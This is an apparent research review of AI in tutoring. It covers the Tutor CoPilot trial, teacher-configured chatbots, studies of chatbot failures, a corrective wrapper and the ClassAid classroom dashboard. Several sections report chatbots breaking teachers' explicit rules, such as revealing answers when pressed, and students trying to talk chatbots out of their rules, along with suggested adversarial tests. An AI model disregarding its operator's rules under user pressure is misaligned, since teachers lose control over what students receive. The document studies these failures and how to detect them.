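The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 in nine schools in a large district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly gave 388 full-time tutors access to the tool, while 395 others worked as usual. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6, roughly 8 to 12 years old, and the district had chosen them because they were behind. The platform gave each student whichever tutor was free, so a student could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in another.

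Each session was meant to end with an exit ticket, a short test that the student takes without help and must pass to reach the next lesson.

| Students who passed the exit ticket | Tutor without access | Tutor with access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

The overall effect is modest but fairly reliable. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, and the result holds in an analysis that allows for some tutors and students being better than others. This is the combined effect of the tool and some extra training, in which tutors studied real mistakes and practised in pairs, though all of FEV's tutors had already had similar lessons on handling mistakes.

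The larger gain for weaker tutors is much less certain. When the researchers compared the gains of the lowest-rated and highest-rated tutors directly, the difference was not statistically significant. A larger gain is plausible, because a poor tutor has more to learn from good advice, and it is the finding people quote most readily.

Tutors opened the tool in only 599 of the 2,014 sessions where they had access to it. Wang and colleagues estimate that it raised the pass rate by 14 points in those sessions, assuming it had no effect in the others. If tutors learn from the suggestions and teach better afterwards, as the designers hope, that assumption is false and 14 points is too high.

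The researchers originally registered the end-of-year maths test as their main outcome. They found no effect, but one would have been hard to detect because tutors changed so often that most students had little exposure to the tool. Based on the exit tickets, they estimate that a full year of using the tool would raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. A study would need around 16,000 students to confirm an effect that small.

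### What changed in the tutors' messages

The researchers trained software to label 241,005 of the tutors' messages by teaching strategy. With the tool, the odds that a message asked the student to explain her thinking were 10% higher, and the odds that it contained generic praise, such as "That's a good try!", were about 9% lower. Stanford SCALE gives the first figure as 10 percentage points, which would be a much larger increase. Only about 3% of messages asked for an explanation without the tool, and tutors sent nearly 60 messages a session. The actual increase is therefore roughly one extra request every six or seven sessions.

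That seems too little to account for four points on the exit ticket. Something else probably helped, most likely better explanations, which tutors singled out for praise. The researchers left explanations and hints out of the analysis because the software couldn't detect them reliably enough.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first reported that tutors with the tool were less likely to give away the answer. The 2025 revision, which accounts for repeated sessions between the same tutor and student, finds no significant difference overall. The drop remains only among the highest-rated tutors and the most experienced ones. The revision also counts only people who took part, so its totals differ from the 900 tutors and 1,800 students in older summaries.

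The tutors' main complaint was that suggestions didn't always fit the student's grade. Some were "too smart", and tutors had to simplify them. This feedback comes from a group discussion that one of the researchers led with 18 tutors. Staff from the company's operations team sat in, and one of the researchers worked part-time for FEV, so the tutors may have held back harsher criticism.

### Composing with help, or judging a draft

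Tutor CoPilot and the Eedi trial both put a person between the AI and the student, but the person's job differs. In the Eedi trial, the tutor gets a finished message from LearnLM after every student reply, with the teaching strategy already chosen, and the quickest thing she can do is send it. A tutor who ignores Tutor CoPilot has to write the message herself. If she asks it for help, she has to choose between strategies, which means thinking about whether the student needs a simpler question or a worked example.

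This ought to reduce automation bias, although the trial didn't test it. A hurried tutor could click the button after every message and send the top suggestion, which would differ from pre-approval only by the extra click. Wang and colleagues noticed that tutors varied widely in how they adapted suggestions, but don't report how many suggestions tutors sent unchanged.

Fewer AI errors should reach students because the AI writes fewer of the messages, but those that do may be harder to catch. Tutors praised the tool for helping them explain topics such as the difference between the mean and the median, and a tutor who needs that help is poorly equipped to notice when the AI's explanation is wrong. Tutors must also recognize when they need help, because the tool advises them only when they click. A tutor who is confidently teaching a mistake has no reason to click and gets no warning.

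The human tutor also reads everything the student writes as it arrives. If a student typed "won't be here next week anyway", the tutor would see it even if it fell below a detector's threshold. The tutor would still have to recognise what the message might mean and know whom to tell.

It is less clear how well the arrangement protects the relationship between tutor and student. Students rated their tutors about 4.3 out of 5 for caring how well they did in maths, whether or not the tutor had the tool. This is somewhat reassuring, but these students rarely had the same tutor twice, so there was little relationship to damage.

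Tutors might also come to depend on the suggestions. We can't tell from the trial, because nobody took the tool away afterwards to see how they taught without it. In a survey at the end, tutors with access to the tool were no more confident about recognising mistakes than tutors without it, and rated themselves no more effective at helping students fix them. But more than a third of the tutors with access never opened the tool.

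The biggest drawback is that every conversation still needs a tutor. The researchers put the cost at about $20 per tutor per year, but J-PAL, a network that specialises in randomised trials, notes in its summary *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* that this excludes salaries. The figure covers access to the model, based on a rate of use where most sessions didn't involve it. In the Eedi trial, by contrast, 14 of the 17 tutors chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature. Tutor CoPilot makes tutors better but doesn't reduce the cost of employing them, so it suits a district that already pays for tutors and has doubts about some of them.

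FEV Tutor added the tool to all its sessions after the trial, but J-PAL reports that the company was no longer active by January 2025. Eedi has since adapted the idea for its own tutors. No one appears to have repeated the trial with a newer model or with students who keep the same tutor.

### How much depends on the human?

Two reviews from 2026 favour keeping people closely involved. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that AI can help if companies design it responsibly and it works alongside human tutors. The more detailed review is the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from a Stanford centre that studies tutoring and belongs to the SCALE initiative. It arranges tutoring by how much human contact the student has:

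- **A human tutor alone:** robust evidence that it works.
- **A human tutor with AI support:** early evidence that it may work as well or better. Tutor CoPilot is the main example.
- **An AI tutor with human support:** early evidence, with results that depend on how schools run it.
- **An AI tutor alone:** effectiveness unknown.

The centre advises districts to prioritise tools that help tutors over tools that teach students directly. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The advice relies heavily on one trial that found a four-point gain on an end-of-session test, and Susanna Loeb co-authored both the trial and the review. The ranking also partly reflects how much research exists on each arrangement, and a lack of research on one doesn't show that it works less well.

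*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), by another Stanford team that includes Loeb, tests more directly what a human adds. The team randomly assigned 355 elementary school students in two districts to use an AI reading tutor either alone or in a small group with a human helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other. They checked in with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading.

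Among the children working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the program, although the schools had set aside time for it. Children with a helper read 71% to 80% more stories, but usage was so low to begin with that this added only one to four minutes a week, compared with the 30 the company recommends. Their reading scores did not improve.

Human helpers got children to use the AI more, but the trials can't show whether a helper would improve children's reading once they used it enough. The trials also have little to do with oversight. The helpers weren't there to check what the AI taught, so the results can't show whether supervision catches bad teaching. Some accounts still use the word "oversight". Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, sums up the centre's findings for Education Week as showing that human oversight helps engagement but not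 achievement.

Langreo also quotes Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University who had no part in the review and partly disagrees with it. He accepts that a lasting relationship with a tutor can motivate students, but says that structured learning software has shown promise without one where schools organise its use well. The review itself cites a study of 181,000 students on a maths platform, in which teacher, school and district factors explained 57% of the variation in use, so the person who matters most may be the teacher who makes sure that students open the program.

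Only some of these comparisons come from experiments:

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor with Tutor CoPilot, or without | Yes, by tutor | The effect of offering advice and training |
| LearnLM with a tutor approving, or a tutor alone | Yes, by session | The effect of AI drafts and human approval together |
| AI reading tutor with a helper, or alone | Yes, by student | The effect of encouragement when use is very low |
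| Tutor CoPilot, or LearnLM with approval | No | Little, because the programmes differ in too many ways |
| Human-led tutoring, or AI-led tutoring in general | No | Where the research is stronger or weaker |

Supervised LearnLM beat tutors working alone by an uncertain 5.5 points, compared with Tutor CoPilot's four points, but this doesn't show that approving drafts works better than asking for advice, because the studies differed in other ways. Eedi's students were teenagers in Britain, its tutors were qualified teachers, its model was newer and its test was a single question on the next topic. To compare the two approaches fairly, a company would have to randomly assign the same tutors to approve drafts in some sessions and request suggestions in others.

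The Stanford centre's scale also includes only the people who are present during tutoring. A chatbot that talks to students by itself would therefore count as AI alone, even if an instructor had designed it for the course, as in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).

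## Chatbots that teachers configure in advance

An instructor who designs a chatbot for her course makes some of the teaching decisions in advance, which may include what it teaches, how it responds to a wrong answer and what it refuses. She is not present when it talks to her students. This approach can serve far more students than having a tutor approve each message, but a language model still writes what the students read.

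### How settings become a system prompt

*Will It Teach as Intended?* describes a platform where school teachers configure chatbots in advance. The teacher writes what the chatbot is for in a box called Purpose and how it should behave in a box called Rules. She can also describe a character and a tone, choose one of six language models, and move sliders for traits such as formality. The software uses a lookup table to turn each slider position into a sentence. It then combines the purpose, the rules and those sentences into one block of text, which it sends to the model followed by the conversation so far and the student's newest message.

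One teacher in the study used the rule "don't give the answer". In a class on equations, the model might receive something like this (everything except the rule is invented):

> Purpose: Help eighth-grade students practise two-step equations such as 3x + 6 = 15.
>
> Rules: Don't give the answer. Ask one question at a time.
>
> Formality (low): Use short, friendly sentences.
>
> From the teacher's file: A common mistake is to add the 6 to the other side instead of subtracting it.
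>
> [The conversation so far, then the student's newest message]

Suppose a student types that she got 7, doesn't know why it's wrong and has to leave in two minutes. The chatbot tells her to subtract 6 from both sides to get 3x = 9, then divide by 3 to get x = 3. The reply is correct, clear and kind, but it breaks the rule against giving the answer. The teacher in the study ran into the same problem with one model, while another model with the same rule did not give the answer.

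When a teacher uploads documents, the platform splits them into chunks of 1,000 characters and searches for text that resembles the student's question. The model receives only what the search returns, so it may never receive an important exception on page nine of a syllabus.

On some platforms, the teacher's text is only part of the prompt. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom chatbot from the company Colleague AI that adds each teacher's prompt to one that educational researchers wrote for all classes. The shared prompt already includes an instruction to guide students instead of answering directly, which a teacher's rule may repeat, refine or contradict.

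### Why a rule in a prompt is not a lock

A platform can end a session after thirty minutes, whatever the student types, because a program checks the clock. No such program enforces a rule written in a prompt. The model receives the rule and the student's plea as parts of one text, and generates a reply that its training makes likely given all of it. Developers train models to give weight to the system prompt but also to be helpful, so a stuck student's request for the solution may lead the model to provide it despite a rule against doing so. *Will It Teach as Intended?* cites research in which chatbots over-cooperated in this way or drifted from their instructions during a conversation. Replies are also partly random, so a rule that held in a test can fail later on the same message.

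The rule may also be unclear. "Don't give the answer" doesn't specify whether the chatbot may confirm that 3 is right or work through 2x + 4 = 10 as an example, or whether the rule still applies after a student has tried five times. A colleague who knew the teacher could probably guess what she meant. Two language models may interpret the rule differently, and then it's hard to say that either broke it.

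Course files can also give a chatbot solutions that students shouldn't see. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programming tutor for 14- to 16-year-olds. Its course files contain the solutions under a heading with an instruction not to show them, and its system prompt also prohibits giving them out. The paper states that restricting the tutor to these files eliminates invented content, but the evaluation can't support that, because it only collected feedback from 13 students and teachers on whether they found the tutor useful. The heading is also just another instruction, and the model can still retrieve the solutions. Deleting them would stop the model from copying them, but it would then have less to check a student's work against, and a current model can solve most school exercises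 anyway.

### What teachers write

Liu and colleagues analysed 94 prompts that teachers in Washington state wrote for the Colleague AI chatbot in spring 2025. The teachers taught grades 6 to 12, in subjects from mathematics to world languages.

| What the prompt contains | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| A detailed, concrete task | 80.9% |
| A finish line, such as "stop after two points with evidence" | 64.1% |
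| At least one instruction on how to help, such as going step by step | 58.5% |
| Any guardrail | 29.8% |
| A rule against direct answers | 19.6% |
| A requirement that the student try before getting help | 5.4% |

These instructions read like good lesson plans. Teachers have long experience describing a task and saying when it is finished, but much less telling a classroom assistant what not to do. The low figure for guardrails reflects more than carelessness, because the teachers knew that the platform's own prompt discouraged direct answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that teachers who still added a rule against direct answers did not trust a single instruction to work.

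College educators show a similar pattern. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 214 chatbots that 87 educators built during an online course about AI. Excluding 27 chatbots that used the template unedited, every prompt specified something the chatbot should do, but only 32.6% included an instruction to withhold direct answers and 9.6% acknowledged that the chatbot might make things up. Some of these omissions are sensible, since a chatbot that tells students when the exam is should answer directly. Others are clear oversights, such as the unfilled template blanks left in 13% of all prompts.

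### What happened when teachers tested their chatbots

In summer 2026, 27 middle-school teachers from two US states used the platform from *Will It Teach as Intended?* in workshops. After a 20-minute introduction, they had about an hour to build a chatbot and try it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rated the chatbots' replies from 1 to 4 against the teacher's message and settings. A chatbot passed if it scored 3 or more.

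| Criterion | Chatbots that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: it addressed the message | 24 of 27 | 88.9% |
| Persona: it had the character and tone the teacher described | 22 of 27 | 81.5% |
| Rules: it followed the teacher's rules | 19 of 27 | 70.4% |
| Purpose: it served the teacher's stated goal | 16 of 27 | 59.3% |

The chatbots did best on the qualities that are easiest to notice. A teacher who tries a few messages gets relevant replies in the friendly voice she asked for, and may conclude that the rest works too. The researchers describe this as a gap between what a chatbot produces and the teacher's ability to judge whether it meets her goal. A second gap lies between her goal and the settings she has for expressing it. One teacher said she hadn't understood what the trait sliders were supposed to do.

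The low score for purpose is probably too harsh. To earn full marks, a reply had to cover everything in the stated purpose, and a chatbot that helps students plan an experiment can't do that in one message, so even a good opening question might score badly. The score for rules is more informative, because a rule such as "ask one question at a time" applies to every reply. But the sample was only 27 chatbots, and three more passes would have put rules level with persona.

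Some rules also seem easier for a chatbot to follow than others. One group of teachers built a chatbot about the water cycle, asked it an off-topic question, and saw it decline to answer. Staying on topic mostly requires recognising the topic, whereas a chatbot that withholds an answer while still being useful has to judge the particular student and moment, which is much closer to teaching.

### What happened with students

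The Washington teachers used 77 of their prompts in class, where 878 students had 1,479 conversations. Fewer than 1% of the conversations went substantially off track. The chatbot gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations where the teacher had written a rule against direct answers, compared with 16.2% where the teacher had not. The rule was not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may come from differences in subject or task, but it is large enough to suggest that the rule is worth including.

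Configuring a chatbot in advance was still far from a guarantee that it would withhold answers. Students received the answer in 26.1% of conversations in which they asked for it outright, compared with 12.5% of those in which they did not. Liu and colleagues say that final answers typically came after a good deal of guidance, which many teachers would accept. Using automated coding, they found no explicit violations of teachers' rules, although chatbots with a rule against direct answers gave final answers in one conversation in thirteen. Presumably the coding model treated the rule as allowing an answer after enough effort. When a rule is ambiguous, the results of automated monitoring can therefore be ambiguous too.

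The chatbots were much better at staying on topic than at getting students to think as deeply as teachers wanted. Students worked below the intended level in 38% of conversations, and in 46% of those where teachers had aimed for strategic reasoning, such as analysing an argument. The gap was smaller where the prompt made clear what counted as finishing the task. Two of the study's six authors work for Colleague AI, but the result is unfavourable to the product.

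*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on failures. The study is by a different group, at Carnegie Mellon University, but draws on the same online course as Xiao and colleagues' study. The educators built their chatbots on Playlab, a nonprofit platform, and 35 of the chatbots reached their intended users, mostly college students, who had 900 conversations with them between February 2025 and July 2026. The researchers also have each chatbot's prompt, so they can compare what the chatbot did with what its author asked for. They sort 29 kinds of failure into four families.

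| Family | What goes wrong | Share of the 900 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Wrong or unsupported content, or crossing a limit in the prompt | Broke an explicit rule: 16.6%; wrong content: 10.1% |
| Workflow | The conversation breaks down or departs from the author's plan | Skipped a required step: 53.8%; didn't explain what it could do: 33.4%; asked several questions at once: 21.1% |
| Diagnostic | The chatbot misreads what the student knows or needs | No single failure above 10% |
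| Pedagogical | Help of the wrong kind, in the wrong amount or at the wrong time | Too much information at once: 27.1%; full solution too early: 8.6%; too many guiding questions: 5.7% |

Chatbots skipped a required step five times as often as they said something false. For example, a prompt might ask for a check-in at the start and a summary at the end, and the chatbot might do neither. A test of factual accuracy would not detect these skipped steps. But some of them are harmless. More than a quarter of the conversations ended after one exchange, and a student who only wants a due date is better off without the check-in.

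The percentages also varied widely between chatbots. One physics tutor gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, or around 61 of the roughly 77 such conversations in the whole dataset. The failure was therefore rare for most of the chatbots, and whoever configured the physics tutor would learn nothing useful from the average of 8.6%.

A language model did most of the coding, so the rates depend on its accuracy. Two researchers first coded 45 conversations independently. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences, agreed on final labels and improved the definitions. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the definitions and ten other conversations as examples. The model's agreement with the final labels on the original 45 conversations was 0.85.

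This is good calibration for the common failures. The model didn't necessarily judge better than a person, since the researchers' discussion had removed their individual mistakes from the labels. The score is also somewhat inflated because the researchers had refined the definitions on the same 45 conversations. It shows little about rare failures, since one that occurs in 6% of conversations would appear only about three times in a sample of that size.

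All the users in EduWild were adults, and children may push a chatbot in other ways or give up sooner. The Washington study is a better guide to schools, although it looked for fewer kinds of failure. Both studies include older models, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

### Why the author's own tests miss failures

Most of the course's educators tested their chatbots. The median educator held three test conversations, and for 61% of the tested chatbots all the testing took place within one day. Xiao and colleagues compared the tests with what users later did and found that the tests had covered 91% of the routine kinds of use but only 26% of the adversarial kinds, such as asking for answers, getting the chatbot to write an assignment, or trying to talk it out of its rules. Users tried to get answers from eight of the chatbots, but the educators had tried this on only two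 of them.

An author can't easily play that student because she knows what the chatbot is for and words her questions accordingly. She wants it to work, so she stops when she gets a good reply. She has no homework due and no reason to ask a fourth time. Authors also left after a median of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 for users, so they saw less of what happens in longer conversations.

Role-play is still worth doing. In *A Piece of Theatre* (2024), teachers designed chatbots for lessons on cyberbullying and tested them by playing a student who witnesses it, which helped them understand how the chatbots behaved. But teachers can only play students they can imagine, so the researchers also offered them replies from a simulated student, which might challenge their assumptions.

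Xiao and colleagues report that 92% of the replies that gave away answers came from chatbots whose prompts already forbade it. This figure may largely describe the physics tutor, which accounts for most such conversations in EduWild. It shows that an author can write the right rule and still have it fail repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens to other authors.

Chatbots that were tested more did not have fewer failures. However, the study covered only 36 chatbots, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from testing, and people who build difficult chatbots may test more because they have more trouble. Playlab also keeps no accessible history of prompt changes, so nobody can tell whether a bad reply in a test led the builder to fix anything.

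Ten minutes spent imitating students who misuse the chatbot would probably help more than a longer session of the usual testing. The equations teacher could ask for the answer outright, repeat the request twice, say that the bus is leaving, paste in the whole worksheet, and guess random numbers until the chatbot confirms one. Xiao and colleagues recommend one test conversation for each kind of misuse that earlier students attempted, which is better than relying on the teacher's imagination.

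### Better forms and simulated students

Separate boxes for different instructions appear to prompt teachers to write down rules they would otherwise leave out. In the workshops, 14 of the 27 teachers limited the chatbot's behaviour in the Rules box, while only six did so in the Purpose box. But a form can also lead people to accept default text instead of deciding for themselves. On Playlab, 96% of the prompts whose authors had written no style instructions of their own still had the template's stock sentence. A box labelled "What must a student do before the chatbot may show a full solution?" would be more useful than one labelled "Rules", because the teacher would have to make a decision otherwise left to the model. Even a perfect form improves only the instructions, which the model may still not follow.

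Teachers can test a chatbot on simulated students. A second language model plays the student, so a teacher can run a hundred conversations overnight. But the simulations are not very lifelike. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on real maths tutoring conversations and found that models that were only prompted to act as a student did poorly. Specially trained models did much better, but their performance was still limited.

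A school therefore shouldn't take success with simulated students as evidence that a chatbot will teach real ones well. Realism matters less when testing whether the chatbot breaks the teacher's rules. If a simulated student demands the answer in fifty different ways and one works, the teacher has found a flaw, even if no child would write like that. If none works, the teacher has learned less, because a child may find another way that does.

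### Tracing what became of the teacher's idea

The gap between what a teacher intends and how the tool behaves grows when software builds a whole app from the teacher's description. In *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026) followed six attempts to build apps this way, made from three accounts at a workshop for educators. The software expanded each description into a specification of 11,000 to 12,000 characters, of which the user's words made up between 2.0% and 7.5%. Much of the added text was useful, such as requirements for accessibility and limits on stored data.

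One user asked for a companion that would discuss originality and AI's contribution to a student's work, and encourage critical thinking. The software classified this request as retrieval practice (exercises in recalling facts) and produced something like flashcards under a related title. An automated check then gave the app a score of 95, where the minimum was 60. The check covered the app's packaging and security, but not whether it matched the user's description. A busy teacher could easily mistake the 95 for a rating of the whole app.

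Kadir and colleagues argue for "accountable translation", in which a teacher can see each important change between her description and the finished app, find out at which stage it occurred, know what any test result covers, and challenge the change in her own terms. They propose a comparison that lists her requirements and marks each as preserved, transformed, not found or unresolved. In this case, the comparison would have shown a dialogue about authorship next to a recall exercise, and the user could have objected before any student saw the app. Error messages should work the same way. The messages in the trace referred to a "reflection journal" but didn't specify what the user should change.

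The diagnosis is convincing, although the evidence is limited. Members of the team had helped to develop the software, they analysed stored records without running the apps, and six attempts are too few to establish how common such changes are. Nobody has yet built and tested the remedy. Its weak point is the word "preserved", because someone has to decide whether the finished app still does what the teacher meant, and if a language model decides, the teacher has one more output to check.

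Ordinary chatbot platforms could adopt a simpler version now by showing the teacher the complete prompt, including the layers she didn't write, and keeping every earlier version of that prompt with the test replies it produced. She could then see whether a sentence she added fixed the problem or broke something else.

### Automatic correction

Liu and colleagues used their findings from EduWild to build a corrective wrapper, software that surrounds a chatbot and leaves the teacher's prompt unchanged. Before any conversation, a model reads the prompt and lists what the student should do, with a supporting quotation for each item. The chatbot then opens by explaining its role. For every reply, the wrapper gives the chatbot the list and six further instructions, one for each failure that had occurred in more than 10% of conversations.

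They tested it on the ten most-used chatbots with 200 American college students, who were paid to play the intended user for at least three minutes. Half of the students, chosen at random, got the original chatbot, and the other half got the wrapped one.

| Failure | Original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
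| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke an explicit rule | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Wrong content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Didn't explain what it could do | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Average number of these six failures per conversation | 1.406 | 0.489 |
| Full solution too early (not a target) | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The average fell by 65%, which is impressive for a change that needs no work from the teacher. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from giving less information and asking fewer questions at a time, which helps students who would otherwise face long blocks of text. The most common failure in real use improved least, and nearly a third of the wrapped conversations still skipped a step the teacher required. Early solutions became more frequent, although with 100 people in each group that could be chance. Liu and colleagues think that telling a chatbot not to ask too many questions may make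 it answer sooner.

The wrapper's instructions closely match the definitions that the automated judge used to count failures, so the test favoured the wrapper. The researchers did not measure learning. The students were role-playing, and someone with a real deadline has more reason to press for an answer. According to an appendix, the model in this experiment saw only the names of the teachers' files, not their contents. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about a syllabus, so the test provides little evidence of how well a wrapped chatbot would use a syllabus's contents.

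The wrapper is a longer prompt. No second program checks a reply before it goes out, so the model can fail to follow the new instructions just as it failed to follow the teacher's. A separate checker that blocked any reply containing the solution would enforce the restriction more reliably, but it would slow the conversation and sometimes block a reply that rightly confirmed the student's own answer.

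### When configuration amounts to control

Configuring a chatbot gives a teacher authority over its prompt and usually fits into the time she has. But when she publishes the chatbot, she knows only what she asked it to do and how it replied to a handful of messages she wrote herself. She can't tell whether her instructions work until she learns how it behaves with students.

How much that matters depends on the instruction. For a rule about tone or staying on topic, a few tests are probably enough, because failures are fairly rare and do little harm. The Washington figures suggest that a rule against giving answers may halve the number of answers, so it is a good precaution but can't be relied on to prevent them. If a student reveals that someone is hurting him, a line in the prompt about telling an adult is not an adequate safeguard, because the prompt alone doesn't alert anyone.

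For the rules in between, a teacher has meaningful control when she can find out that a rule is failing and do something about it. The equations teacher would replace "don't give the answer" with a rule that two colleagues reading a transcript would interpret the same way, such as "don't state the value of x until the student has written two attempts with working". She would try to get the model her students will use to break the rule, and try again if the platform changes the model. After the first lesson, she would read the conversations of a few students who finished suspiciously fast. If the rule had failed, she would change it or stop using the chatbot for that task.

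That is perhaps an hour's extra work for each chatbot, and colleagues who teach the same course could share it. A school that won't provide the hour should say that its chatbot has a teacher's instructions, not that it is under a teacher's control. Even a careful teacher may discover the problem only after 28 students have copied the answer, unless she can see it happening and change what the AI does during the lesson.

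## ClassAid: changing what the AI does during a lesson

ClassAid, a human-on-the-loop system for programming classes, lets an instructor follow students' conversations with an AI assistant as they happen and change how the assistant responds. *ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports a trial in one university class.

### What a teacher stops seeing

The English classes in *When Scaffolding Breaks* show why a teacher might want to change what the AI does during a lesson. Over six weeks, 157 eighth-graders at a South Korean middle school wrote short essays with a chatbot that gave step-by-step hints. Because students took many of their questions to the chatbot, the teacher heard the same question repeated less often. Repeated questions had been the teacher's cue to stop the writing and give the whole class a short lesson.

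The students' work gave little warning either. The lowest-scoring students built sentences with the chatbot that were 86% grammatical, but when they wrote on the same topic without help two or three weeks later, they correctly reproduced only 14%. The researchers selected this group by its scores on that later test, so a poor result was expected, but a teacher could not have predicted it from the classwork.

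Nobody had decided which questions the teacher should answer and which the chatbot should. Students brought simple questions to the teacher, who kept telling them to ask the chatbot. The teacher gained time to walk around the room, but four or five of the 26 students still took most of their attention. These observations come from three lessons and an interview with one teacher, so other classes may differ.

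The chatbot also gave everyone the same kind of help. Weaker students often answered its hints with "I don't know", and most of their confused or annoyed messages came in the second half of a conversation. If the teacher had been able to change the chatbot's behaviour for individual students, it could have given these students more direct help. The researchers recommend a live dashboard and an alert for students who rely too much on the AI, but did not build either.

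### Four modes and three alerts

ClassAid's assistant answers students' questions about their code. It also offers help unprompted, for instance when a student has done nothing for four minutes. The instructor can choose among four modes, for one student or for the whole class.

| Mode | What a student gets when her bar chart comes out blank |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | A question or hint, such as what she expects the vertical axis to show |
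| Technical | An explanation of the error and the code that fixes it |
| Automatic | Either of these; the model chooses, based on her questions, errors and history |
| Silent | No reply |

The instructor's dashboard has a card for each student, with their name, a score for each finished task and a colour for the current mode. Clicking the card opens the full conversation. One chart shows how many of each student's questions ask for an answer and how many show some thinking. Another counts the coding errors across the class. The software also marks a student's card when one of three fixed rules applies.

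| Alert | When it appears | Times in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | In automatic mode, the AI gives technical help three times in a row | 4 |
| Process | The student clicks "dislike" on three replies within one task | 3 |
| Outcome | The student finishes a task in under three minutes | 8 |

### How one student's assistant went silent

During the trial, one student kept asking the assistant for the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the instructor first noticed. It may have been from the chart of question types, because the software labels each question as it arrives and the student's count of answer-seeking questions would have grown with every request. In automatic mode, three technical replies in a row would also have triggered an agent alert.

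From there, the instructor can open the card, read the conversation and select silent mode. The software saves the new setting, and the assistant checks it before responding. The label at the top of the student's screen changes immediately. In this case, the student noticed and asked the instructor about it, and they talked about the value of thinking independently.

This is real control that took effect within the lesson, but it worked partly because the student was willing to ask. About six of the ten students interviewed said they were more likely to turn to AI than to an instructor when they were stuck, mainly because they felt shy or uncomfortable. Silent mode could leave a student like that with no help. Switching to hints first seems safer, and an instructor who chooses silence should speak to the student.

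### One lesson with 54 students

The trial was a single 75-minute session with 54 computer science graduate students, an instructor and two teaching assistants. The students had 50 minutes to draw two charts in Vega-Lite, a chart-making language new to most of them.

The staff started everyone on hints. After ten minutes nobody had finished, so they switched the class to automatic mode. Once half the students had completed the first chart, the staff gave technical help to those still struggling and returned the class to hints for the second chart. In total they changed the whole class's mode eight times and changed it individually for 22 students. Five students got help in person.

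The dashboard also let the instructor see where students were struggling, which the English teacher could no longer do. When the error chart showed the same mistake across the class, the instructor explained a concept she had left out. Another student made no progress even with technical help, because the student had never used an AI tool and did not know how to ask it a question. Changing the AI's mode would not have solved this problem, so the instructor taught the student how to ask.

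Alerts played a smaller part than the design suggests. The staff dealt with 12 of the 15 alerts, but they looked at the conversations of 46 students, at least 31 of whom had not triggered one. They were checking almost everybody, with one staff member for every 18 students.

A schoolteacher alone with 28 students would have to open about 24 conversations to match that coverage. By the end of the trial, the average conversation held ten questions and twenty AI replies, which would take five minutes to read at ten seconds per message, so she could only skim. Zhang and colleagues report from interviews that the dashboard reduced the instructor's mental load, but they did not measure that load, and they acknowledge that managing modes in a larger class could add to the instructor's work.

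The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ClassAid improved learning. Students mildly agreed that the instructor's mode changes helped them (4.9 on a seven-point scale) and agreed more strongly that they would like to set the mode themselves (5.4). One professor objected that students might always choose technical help. A student suggested a button for requesting a change, which would avoid this problem but give the instructor another queue to watch.

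### How accurate the information was

Two instructors checked about half of the students' questions and the AI's responses to them. The paper's headline figures measure how often the instructors agreed with each other, not how often the AI was right. The ratings themselves are more useful, because agreement would also be 100% if both instructors judged every response wrong.

| What the instructors checked | Rated mostly correct (first, second instructor) | Agreement between them |
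|---|---|---|
| Hints | 92%, 91% | 95% |
| Technical help | 96%, 94% | 94% |
| Choice between the two in automatic mode | 88%, 82% | 89% |
| Label for the type of question | 94%, 92% | 96% |

These are good results, but the instructors judged labels that the AI had already assigned, which invites automation bias. Having them label the questions before seeing the AI's labels would have been a stricter test. The ratings cover whether hints were correct, but the paper doesn't report how often a hint gave away the solution. Heuristic mode is an instruction in a prompt, so it can fail the same way as a teacher's rule against giving answers.

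Nobody rated the alerts. At most eight students finished a task in under three minutes, when the average was about 20 minutes, and the paper doesn't report how many of them had cut corners and how many were just quick. Without that breakdown, a teacher can't know how far to trust the alert.

### Lumilo: earlier evidence that live information helps

An older system, the mixed-reality glasses Lumilo, did go through a controlled trial. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how the researchers designed the glasses with teachers. While students used a rule-based maths tutor, the glasses showed the teacher who was idle, stuck or misusing hints. In The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*, Holstein mentions the common assumption that the students who most need help are the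 least likely to raise their hands.

The trial involved 286 middle-school students in 18 classes. Students learned more when their teachers had the full live information than in ordinary lessons with the same tutor. Tes reports that teachers with the glasses spent more of their time on students with lower prior ability, which narrowed the gap in learning.

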